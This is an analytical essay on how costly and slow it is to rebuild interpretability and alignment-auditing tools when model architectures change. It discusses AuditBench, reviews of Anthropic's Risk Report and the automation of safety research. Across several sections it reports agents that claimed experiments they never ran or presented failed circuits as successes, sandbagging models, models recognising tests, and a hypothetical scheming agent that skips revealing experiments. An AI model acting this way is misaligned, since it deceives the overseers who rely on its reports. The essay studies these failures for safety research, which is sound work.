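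Activation oracles may be the easiest internal tool to rebuild for a new architecture. Anthropic describes them as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. Once researchers can extract a vector at each token, they could therefore train a new model to interpret its own activations without labeling a dictionary or designing a graph. But like an SAE, an oracle trained on the residual stream would miss the recurrent state.

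This evidence comes from a narrow range of architectures. AuditBench's main results are for Llama 3.3 70B, and Sheshadri and colleagues also trained versions of the models on Qwen 3 14B, another standard transformer. The summary of *Circuit Oracle* doesn't name its models, and the existing transcoder tools for attribution graphs replace a transformer's MLPs. Anthropic doesn't publish the architecture of the Claude models it audits. Steering and probes have worked on Mamba outside auditing games, and no published auditing game seems to have used a hybrid model as its target.

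On AuditBench, the tools that don't depend on the architecture performed best. With a helper model, they raised the success rate 16 to 22 points above that of plain chat, while most of the internal tools raised it about 3 points. If those results hold for hybrids, a change of architecture would weaken an automated audit only slightly, mainly because the internal tools contribute so little now.

There are reasons not to rely on conversation alone. Text completion with a helper model succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A tool that asks a model to continue raw text works well when the model's training resembled raw documents. On the hardest group, trained on demonstrations and then with the stronger concealment method, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool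 beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier game in which access to the models' outputs alone wasn't enough to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests.

The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than real ones. Researchers trained each of them into a finished model, and such narrow training tends to leave a small, readable trace in the activations. A goal that emerged gradually during the training of a new architecture might leave no such trace, and investigators would have no version of the model without the goal to compare it with.

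### What an audit can certify today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses audit results to help argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown to the company. It gives four reasons: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report argues instead that the expected harm is low. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

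The AuditBench results support that distinction. Investigators with nothing but chat reliably found flattery, which appears in ordinary replies, and rarely found contextual optimism.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

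The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models, so they could judge only the strength of its argument. Still, Anthropic had full access to its own models, years of experience with them and some of the best auditing agents available. An outside group auditing an unfamiliar hybrid would have fewer of these advantages.

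Some of the difficulty in auditing a new model would exist with any architecture. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

Automated searches can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In July 2026, Anthropic used an agentic search of about 141,000 transcripts to look for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during security tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for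 METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That kind of search uses records of what a model did, so it would work just as well on a hybrid. So would the argument from limited capabilities, which depends on what a model can do and requires no knowledge of its internals. But that argument gets weaker as models become more capable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

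## What a rebuild costs and how long it takes

An audit that only involves talking to a new model can start as soon as the model can answer questions, but most of a rebuild has to be done in order, starting with access to activations and ending with checked explanations. For some steps, most of the cost is compute and language-model calls, while others still depend on experts.

### The cost of each step

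The missing figures in this table are mostly working hours, which some laboratories may have recorded privately.

| Step | What drives the cost | Known figures | Missing figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Expert hours for a new kind of layer, agent time otherwise | More than ten adapters in one agent-assisted batch | Hours per adapter or new component |
| Dictionary training | Compute | 544 SAEs for seven models in Qwen-Scope | Total compute |
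| Labelling | Model calls | $20 to about $41,000 per 100,000 features | Hours spent spot-checking labels |
| Localisation | Expert hours to define the graph, then runs of the model | About 3,400 to 20,000 runs per behaviour for ACDC, three passes for EAP | Hours to define a graph for a new kind of layer |
| Explanation | Model calls, and expert hours where agents design poor tests | 14.2 tool calls per component | Price and expert hours per component |
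| Checking | Expert hours and repeated experiments | 67 of 87 known problems caught by a reviewing agent | Hours of human review per finding |

A rough estimate can fill the gap for dictionary training. Each SAE for Qwen3.5-9B has two matrices of 4,096 × 65,536 numbers, which makes 17.2 billion numbers over 32 layers. Training takes about six operations per number for each token, and running the model takes about two per parameter. For an assumed 1 billion tokens, the total is

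(6 × 17.2 billion + 2 × 9 billion) × 1 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations

An H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, would need about 84 hours if it sustained 400 trillion operations per second. At $2.50 an hour, the price used in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), this comes to $210. Ten times as many tokens and a few failed runs would raise the cost to several thousand dollars.

Expert time is more expensive. Jaffe and Sherburn value their human experts' time at $119 an hour, so a month of work, or about 160 hours, costs about $19,000. The model calls needed to explain a circuit probably cost much less. Haklay and colleagues' agent made about as many calls per component as the labelling agent made per feature, which suggests that explaining a circuit of 26 heads would cost tens of dollars, even if each call were several times longer.

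The costly decisions come before these calls, when someone chooses which parts of an unfamiliar layer to expose and which units to search among.

### Why human time sets the limit

Suppose agents take over a share f of the work and do it s times faster. The time left, as a fraction of the original, is

(1 − f) + f/s

The time a rebuild takes follows Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. Better agents can shrink the time spent on automated work almost to nothing, but the rest of the work still goes at human speed.

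The table applies the formula to a manual rebuild that takes 300 days. That figure is an assumption, chosen to make the comparison concrete.

| Share automated | Speed-up of that share | Time left | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 times | 24% | 72 |
| 80% | Unlimited | 20% | 60 |
| 50% | 20 times | 52.5% | About 158 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 50% | 150 |

Automating 80% of the work instead of 50% saves more than 80 days, while making the automated work infinitely fast instead of 20 times faster saves at most 12 days.

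The formula assumes a fixed amount of human work, but agents can increase that work by producing more results to check. If an agent explains 1,000 components overnight and an expert needs half an hour to check each one, the checking takes 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Checking a sample would take less time, but reviewers have reason to make the sample large because some agents have reported experiments they never ran. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that review becomes the bottleneck in software if Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

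Two estimates of the overall speed-up at Anthropic are close to the cases in the table. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. At that rate, the same work would take about 25% of the original time, although Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's report that code merged per day had risen eightfold, and concludes that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. The same work would then take less than 50% of the original time. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

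Both estimates are for the first half of 2026, and agents have improved since. But the estimates cover ordinary research at a company that knows its own systems well. A rebuild for an unfamiliar architecture would probably involve more of the work that is hardest for agents.

More recent evidence is hard to use. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

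### Finishing before the next release

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and those of K3.1 Pro 100 days later, on 4 November. Under the assumptions above, a rebuild with 80% of the work automated would finish 28 days before the second release, and one with 50% automated would finish about 58 days after it. With a 20-fold speed-up, agents would have to do about 70% of the work for the rebuild to finish in 100 days.

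Even the faster rebuild leaves little slack, because an extra 30 days of checking would make it finish after the second release. If the 300 days are working days, the faster rebuild takes 72 working days, which is the number of weekdays between the two releases.

K3.1 Pro didn't require a full rebuild. Its main change to attention, Raschka notes, affected only 24 of the 93 layers. An adapter or circuit graph made for the other 69 would need little work, although the SAEs and circuits might still need redoing.

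Researchers also had at least six months' warning of K3's design before its weights appeared. Raschka describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model that Moonshot released in 2025. A team could have used the smaller model to work out how to access and divide KDA layers. It would still have had to locate K3's own circuits, but it would already have done some of the slowest human work. One pair of releases from one developer can't establish how often architectures change in general.

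Agents have also begun to design architectures. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents with a 24-hour search budget produced 14 designs, some of them transformer-Mamba hybrids. In AIRA-Design, agents write new attention mechanisms. If developers adopt such designs, rebuilds could become more frequent.

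### How good agents are at research

How much of a rebuild agents can take over depends partly on whether they can choose good experiments and learn from the results. TasteVal measures this on eight AI research tasks, such as curating training data. A model or a person acts as the researcher, proposing experiments and interpreting the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100.

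At least two experts attempted each task, and the better or best attempt became the baseline. If that expert needed 40 GPU hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, then

compute multiplier = 40 / 20 = 2

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

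The multiplier differs from s in the rebuild formula because it leaves out any time saved on programming, since the experts used the same coding agent. It applies best to work in which running experiments takes most of the time. If choosing better experiments were the only gain, s would be 2.3, and automating 80% of the work would cut the rebuild from 300 days to about 164, or 55% of the original time.

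TasteVal's tasks also resemble some steps of a rebuild more than others. Each task has a fast, reliable score. Dictionary training and circuit search have such scores too, in reconstruction error and faithfulness, but there is no equally good score for an explanation of a component. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant, and 0.54 probably understates the model's relative ability because the experts in the baseline still had the scoring function.

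Models were worse than experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied between runs and discarded single-run improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another random seed. A rebuild could require repeat runs, which would use more compute but wouldn't need an expert to intervene each time.

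Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found no component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Most combined existing methods, and 8% changed one. The lack of original ideas may matter less for a rebuild than for finding a new paradigm. Wang, Ge and colleagues found Mamba's induction circuit by adapting activation patching to recurrent states, without inventing a new kind of method.

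People are still better than models at choosing what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' judgments of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The estimated rate for another human researcher was 77%, and guessing would give 50%.

Agents can do much more once people have set the problem. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents looked for ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result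 didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a method that agents develop on a small hybrid could fail in the same way on a large one.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure how much of this kind of work AI already does. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

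The 26% can't serve as f either, because people spend time supervising the tasks Claude leads, and tasks it only collaborates on may also go faster. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, so the share for interpretability could be quite different. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic also acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

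An outside test in November had less favourable results. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

### When could agents do the whole job?

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a 2025 forecast, gives a 66% confidence interval of 2027 to 2030 for the automation of open-ended interpretability research. That research includes developing new paradigms, which is more than most rebuilds would need. The forecast is based on the assumptions that automating it requires AI able to complete tasks that take people 40 to 1,000 hours, and that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 100 to 250 days.

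If AI can now complete tasks of length H₀, the wait until it can complete tasks of length H is

wait = doubling time × log₂(H / H₀)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, and a recent doubling time of about four months. Starting from 16 hours, the time horizon would reach 40 hours after 1.3 doublings and 1,000 hours after 6. If it doubles every four months, it would have passed 40 hours in autumn 2026 and would reach 1,000 in spring 2028. If it doubles every 250 days, it would reach 1,000 hours in 2030.

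These dates are only as good as the comparison with software, the source of the measured task lengths, and explanations of circuits are harder to test than code. The author therefore makes the forecast depend on automatic verification and proposes a way to achieve it:

1. One agent develops an interpretability method and applies it to a model.
2. A second agent uses the output on tasks that the first has never seen, such as predicting how much each example in a prompt contributes to the model's answer.
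3. The first agent earns a reward if its method makes the second more accurate or reduces the compute it needs, compared with working without the method.

The tasks must take a lot of work to solve by studying behaviour alone but little work to check. The author thinks that about 25 tasks would be enough. Because each task concerns only the model's inputs and outputs, the same set could in principle be used to reward useful methods for a transformer or a hybrid. People would not have to choose the units of a recurrent layer in advance, which is one of the slowest human steps in a rebuild.

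A commenter on the post pointed out that the proposed procedure trains only the first agent. Without training, the second agent may be unable to use an unfamiliar kind of output. The author replied that the second agent should have some access to the model being studied, and that omitting this was an oversight.

The commenter also objected that the first agent's output need not make sense to people, so the procedure might automate something other than interpretability. The author agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. This objection is more serious for a rebuild, which is partly meant to replace explanations that people could read.

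By the author's own estimates, that outcome is quite possible. The author gives a 5% chance to a complete translation of the network into understandable parts and 35% to structures like features or circuits that account for much of its performance. The author gives 25% to a collection of specialised tools without systematic insight, and 15% to methods that don't look inside the model outperforming interpretability on every task. The remaining 20% covers other outcomes.

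The procedure also excludes tasks that only another language model can grade, because the first agent could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. This makes it harder to train agents directly to find situations in which a model would behave badly. The author also doubts that the resulting methods would reveal scheming towards a goal that extends over much longer periods than the training texts.

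## Whether cheap rebuilding changes the case for architecture-specific work

If agents will soon redo interpretability work with little effort, researchers have less to lose from a change of architecture, but they may also have less reason to do the work today. Which effect is larger depends on how useful the work is now and how much it will help the agents later.

### Findings with an expiry date

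Matt Farr and colleagues argue against architecture-specific work in *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), from the research group Groundless. A system's substrate is whatever it runs on, which for a language model includes its architecture and hardware. Farr and colleagues think that safety work on a model's internals assumes that, as AI systems become more capable, their internal structure will stay stable enough for today's techniques to remain relevant. They call this assumption fixity of structure. Such work also assumes that people can use a system's internal structure to predict its behavior reliably.

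Earlier interpretability methods lost much of their value when developers moved from recurrent networks to transformers, because attention let information bypass the step-by-step processing those methods assumed. More recently, researchers showed that Mamba's recurrent computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter the transformer tools before they could use the equivalence.

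Architectures designed by AI systems could be harder to study. Farr and colleagues mention a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reprogrammable chip in 1996 to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the chip were essential because the circuit relied on electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring parts. An engineer working only from the wiring diagram would have overlooked them, because no wire linked them to the path from input to output.

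This is worse for safety because the most capable models most need checking, and developers build those last, after they have had the most opportunities to change the design.

Some findings could become outdated even if the architecture stays the same. A probe that detects planning inside a language model might miss a plan that the model keeps in a file when it works as an agent. Rebuilding the probe for a new network wouldn't fix this.

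Farr and colleagues criticize architecture-specific work, but their own remedy resembles the hedge in relying on AI to make rebuilding fast. They want people to record their insights informally and AI systems to translate them into exact methods for each new substrate. They hope this will make work that now takes many hours as quick as changing a variable. The proposal is speculative, and people would still have to supply the insights.

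### Is a second model easier than the first?

The interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim, writing in *StefanHex's Shortform*, isn't too worried about methods that work on only one architecture. He thinks the biggest hurdle is understanding even one AI that produces advanced language, from about the level of GPT-2 upwards. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that speaks English, or how GPT-2 does it. He expects the first such model to be much harder to explain than the second, just as a first alien mind would be harder to understand than another one.

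Nobody has fully explained any language model yet, so the claim that a second would be easier to explain than the first is a prediction. The evidence from individual mechanisms is mixed. Researchers who knew the transformer's induction circuit found its counterpart in Mamba by adapting a familiar experiment, but the familiar account of retrieval didn't include anything like the Address block in Qwen3.5-9B. A second model is probably easier to explain only to the extent that it uses the same algorithms as the first.

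One reader replied that the real worry is relevance, because if language models aren't the route to human-level AI, studying them explains systems much weaker than the ones people are concerned about, however well the methods transfer. Another suggested that developers may need to interpret only one model at each level of capability, provided they can make a good enough case for using that one. A developer could then stay with an architecture that people understand. However, hybrids need far less memory for long texts, and competitors might not accept the same restriction.

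It also matters what counts as expiring. A specific technique can become useless while the principles behind it survive. ROME, a method for changing a fact that a transformer has learned, is an example. It uses causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where the model stores the fact, then makes a rank-one edit to a weight matrix:

new W = W + uvᵀ

where u and v are vectors chosen to change that fact and disturb others as little as possible. ROME as published is specific to transformers, but causal tracing and rank-one edits aren't. Someone would still have to find the right matrix in a new architecture, which could be most of the work.

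Heimersheim doubts that methods such as SAEs will suddenly break on larger models, because they take no human concepts as input and rely only on mathematical structure in the model. He accepts that this structure could change someday. A new architecture is a harder test for these methods than a larger model, because developers may change the structure on purpose, as Moonshot did when it replaced the residual stream in Kimi K3.

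### A two-period model

Suppose a team can study today's architecture now or wait until later. Five numbers describe the choice:

- c is the cost of doing the work now.
- b is the benefit the work brings now, for example by improving audits of current models.
- p is the probability that the architecture changes before the later period.
- r₀ is the cost of doing the work later from scratch.
- r₁ is the cost of redoing it later on a new architecture, for a team that has already studied the old one.

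Let B be the value of having the findings in the later period, and assume that B is large enough for the work to be worth doing then in either case. A team that works now pays again only if the architecture changes. A team that waits pays r₀ whether it changes or not. Their expected results are

working now = b − c + B − p r₁

waiting = B − r₀

and the advantage of working now is the difference,

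advantage = b − c + r₀ − p r₁

The table uses b = 6 throughout. The numbers are invented and only their relative sizes matter.

| Case | c | r₀ | r₁ | Advantage at p = 0.5 | Advantage at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | −3 |
| Agents later only | 10 | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3.8 |
| Agents cheap only because of earlier work | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Agents cheap already | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4.2 |

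Without agents, the expiry argument is strong. Working now is better only if p is below 0.6, so a team that expects the architecture to change should wait.

When rebuilding takes fewer resources (a lower r₁), p matters less. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the advantage by 0.4 × r₁, which is 4 points when r₁ is 10 and 0.8 points when r₁ is 2. This is the effect people mean when they call automation a hedge.

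But agents that make the work easier also help the team that waits. If the agents arrive later and don't depend on earlier work, the team saves 8 points by waiting and gives up only the present benefit of 6. Waiting would then be 2 points better even if the architecture were certain to stay the same. In this case the hedge removes most of the architecture risk, but it also removes the reason to do the work now.

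The general pattern is easiest to see when earlier work doesn't help, so that r₀ and r₁ are both equal to r. The advantage becomes

b − c + (1 − p) r

As r approaches zero, only b − c remains. A team that expects rebuilding to take almost no effort should therefore ask whether the work's immediate benefits justify doing it.

If it doesn't, the work can still be worthwhile by reducing the effort later work takes. With c = 10, r₁ = 2 and p = 0.5, working now is the better choice if the effort of starting from scratch, r₀, is above 5, so earlier work would have to save the agents more than 3 points.

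### Does earlier work make agents cheaper?

The steps of a rebuild belong in different rows of the table. Labelling already takes little work, so it belongs in the last row. Finding circuits in unfamiliar layers still takes expert time, so it is closer to the first row. As agents improve, it could move to the second or third row, depending on how much today's work helps them.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to expect even unfinished research to help. People can hand it to later AI researchers, and without it they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue. The post applies this mainly to theoretical work such as decision theory, and treats language model interpretability as more likely to be useful soon.

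A commenter on the post disagreed about the size of the effect, guessing that short timelines make long-term research about ten times less useful. Some earlier thought is better than none, but the time could be spent on other things. Flawed research could also entrench bad ideas, which in the model would make r₁ larger than r₀. For example, the transformer account of retrieval could mislead an agent studying a hybrid.

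Some evidence comes from another kind of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy. Thirty runs started from ideas by experienced human researchers, and these did no better than 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

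This counts against the hope that people's early ideas will guide later agents. However, both groups of agents read the same survey of earlier research, and both worked towards benchmarks that people had built and validated. The benchmarks seem to have mattered a great deal. When agents optimised for one benchmark instead of several, their results didn't generalise. A good set of tests may therefore be the most valuable thing to leave behind for a rebuild. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment scored every method, and explanations of circuits are harder to score.

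*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes another way earlier work could matter. Its author, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also supplies the ideas. The author thinks that in interpretability, people often solve a hard conceptual question and then quickly automate the answer, as with labelling features and combining them into circuits.

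On this view, a rebuild takes little work only after somebody has worked out what to automate, as in the third row. The author expects small variations on SAEs to be easy to automate soon and entirely new paradigms to be very hard, partly because researchers still lack clear ways to evaluate them. A hybrid architecture probably needs something between a small variation and a new paradigm. People have had to choose new units for recurrent layers but have kept the basic idea of patching.

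The same author expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. The purpose of preparing is to gain a head start of months or years, so that each AI system can help make its successor safer. This head start is a present benefit and belongs in b, and it can justify work that agents will later redo better.

Some projects may also be worth delaying. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* suggests writing a detailed plan for a large engineering project and leaving the project itself to later agents. In its example, a researcher completes ten small projects in six months and the large one in two more, only a month longer than the seven months the large one would have taken alone. An enormous feature dictionary might be a good project to delay. Projects that other work depends on are worse candidates, because delaying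 them delays that work too.

The surest way to make the decision independent of later costs is to choose work with a high b. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with progress measured on proxy tasks. If a method improves the monitoring of a current model enough to justify developing it, it matters little whether the method stops working on new architectures. That standard is hard to meet. On AuditBench, most of the tools that use a model's internals added little to plain chat with the model.

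### What the model leaves out

The result depends on the assumption that later work is worth doing whether or not agents arrive. Suppose instead that agents never arrive and the findings are worth only 5 in the later period. A team that waited would not do the work, since it would cost 10. At p = 0.5, a team that works now can expect 6 − 10 + 0.5 × 5 = −1.5, so the first row changes from an advantage of 1 to a disadvantage of 1.5. Expiry is most damaging when the findings are not worth the cost of replacing them.

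Errors can also reverse a result. Suppose a later rebuild by agents has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake that nobody notices, and the mistake would cause a loss of 50. The expected loss is 5. If this raises both r₀ and r₁ from 2 to 7, the second row at p = 0.5 changes from −3 to −0.5. If present work also gives people enough understanding to catch the mistake, r₁ stays at 2 and the advantage becomes 2. Present work could then be worthwhile for what it teaches the people who will check the agents, even if the agents reuse none of its findings.

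Deadlines also favour working now. Suppose that the later findings are worth 20, and that any later work has a 30% chance of finishing too late to be useful. A team that waits loses 6 on average. A team that works now faces this risk only if the architecture changes, so it loses 3 on average at p = 0.5. Including this risk raises the second row from −3 to 0 at p = 0.5, but only from −3.8 to −3.2 at p = 0.9, because the team that worked now then has a 90% chance of having to start again too.

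The model has a single later period, but architectures can change more than once. Five rebuilds that each take 2 units of effort take as much in total as one that takes 10. The numbers also depend on one another. Better agents lower r₁, but they may raise p by designing new architectures, as Meta's agents have started to do.

### When the agents fail just as the findings expire

Agents may be a poor hedge if the change in architecture that makes old findings useless also makes the agents less reliable, because they would work less well when they are needed to replace those findings.

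An average error rate can hide how much worse agents do on unfamiliar architectures. If agents make serious errors in 2% of studies on familiar architectures and 18% of studies on unfamiliar ones, and half of all studies are of each kind, the average is 10%. But a rebuild involves only unfamiliar architectures, so the relevant rate is 18%. Nearly all published tests of how well agents explain circuits use transformers, and many use circuits the agents could remember.

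Errors can also be correlated. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a model's alignment or combining many results into one estimate of risk.

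Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is still 10%. In a rebuild, the shared assumption could be the choice of units. Ten agents that each patch one layer at a time could agree with one another and all miss a mechanism that spans several layers, like the Address block.

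Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why such errors could be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Agents share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

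In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment research can't always rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This is a stronger objection to using a rebuild as proof of safety than to using it for research. In research, if an agent mislabels a recurrent layer and a later experiment contradicts it, the mistake wastes some time.

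Commenters on *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* had similar worries. One hoped that nobody would be catastrophically misled into outsourcing a part of the work that is hard to check. Another feared that people would automate the empirical work without its theoretical foundations, and thought automated interpretability was especially likely to lead to this, despite its benefits. They offered no evidence, but agents have already presented failed circuits as successes, which shows how people could start to be misled about work that is hard to check.

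Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, largely because people can evaluate some kinds of research much better than others. Some work can be judged by whether it improves a numerical score. Ordinary empirical science usually can't, but experiments can still show that an interpretation is wrong. In what he calls conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and they have a weak record of reaching agreement. He would automate the empirical work first, then use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research.

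Most of a rebuild is the kind of research he is hopeful about. Circuit searches have faithfulness scores, and researchers can test an explanation of a component by predicting what will happen when they change that component. At the end, someone has to make the harder judgement of whether the explained parts cover enough of the model to rule out a hidden goal. Cheap agents would get to that judgement sooner but wouldn't necessarily make it any better.

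Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. People accept a colleague's results partly because they trust the colleague to be trying to get them right. With an AI system, some of that trust could come from interpretability. This is a problem for the hedge because the best available agent may run on the new architecture. Developers would then be using it to rebuild the tools they need to decide whether to trust it. They could instead use an agent based on an older, better understood model, but it would probably be less capable.

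One of Carlsmith's reasons for optimism weakens at the same moment. He thinks current models are very unlikely to be scheming (secretly working against their developers to gain power). If AI that can do top-level research arrives soon, he expects it to resemble current models in its training, reasoning in text and broad architecture, and so perhaps not to scheme either. A hybrid trained in the usual way keeps most of that resemblance, but a model that reasons in vectors instead of text would keep much less.

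If an agent might be scheming, Carlsmith would use it only for work that people can check very thoroughly, and only as a temporary measure. Rebuilding is fairly well suited to this, because a reviewer can rerun the experiments. But a scheming agent could run its experiments honestly and skip the ones that would reveal something.

The change could also come before the agents are ready. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If that holds for architecture design and interpretability, new designs will arrive faster while rebuilds are still slow.

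Suppose the architecture has changed (p = 1) and agents can't yet help, so the effort of starting from scratch is c = 10. With b = 6, the team that worked early is better off only if r₁ is below 6. To achieve that, it must reuse a good part of what it learned, so knowing how to choose units would be worth more than a list of head addresses.

Putting even capable agents to use takes time. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's optimistic scenario, in which AI speeds up work threefold for one year and tenfold for another. That would be about 13 years of work, but he expects integration delays and other difficulties to halve that. Heimersheim argues that automated research could fit decades of interpretability work into months or years, which would cancel out the problem of short timelines. A reader replied that only the AIs would get those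 decades, while people would have to understand the results in ordinary time and would depend on the AIs' advice as they did so.

### Work that keeps the hedge sound

These failures suggest which present work would keep its value through a change of architecture. The clearest need is for small non-transformer test models with known circuits, like the transformers in InterpBench. A useful set would include some deliberately awkward cases:

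- a recurrent layer that has to erase an old value when a new one arrives, so that an explanation that mentions only storage is wrong;
- a mechanism spread over several consecutive layers, so that patching any one of them shows nothing;
- a task that the model solves differently from a standard transformer, so that an agent relying on the published literature gets it wrong.

Small models with planted circuits are tidier than real ones, so an agent that scores well on them could still fail on a frontier hybrid. But a bad score would be a clear reason to doubt that the agent could handle the hybrid.

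Bowkis and colleagues suggest a complementary test of agents on research completed after their training data ends. For example, researchers could give Qwen3.5-9B to an agent whose training ended before anyone published the Address block, cut off the agent's internet access, and ask how the model looks up a value in a dictionary. This would test the whole process, including the choice of units, on a real model. The published answer might be incomplete, so reviewers would need to examine any unexpected mechanism before marking it wrong.

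A full rehearsal could estimate the unknown numbers in the two-period model. One group of agents, given everything people had learned about transformers, would rebuild tools, features and circuits for an unfamiliar hybrid. Another group would attempt the same task with only the model and general instructions. The difference in cost would estimate r₀ − r₁, although it would be hard to remove the knowledge of transformers already in the agents' underlying models. Chen and colleagues' comparison of 30 runs with 30 others is a good template. The organisers should record expert hours as well as the price of model calls, since expert time limits how fast the work can go.

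Reviewers need practice as well. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with its own agents, tries to find them. For a rebuild, the hidden errors could include a badly chosen unit that all later results depend on. This would show whether reviewers can catch mistakes that the agents share, which comparing the agents' results would miss.

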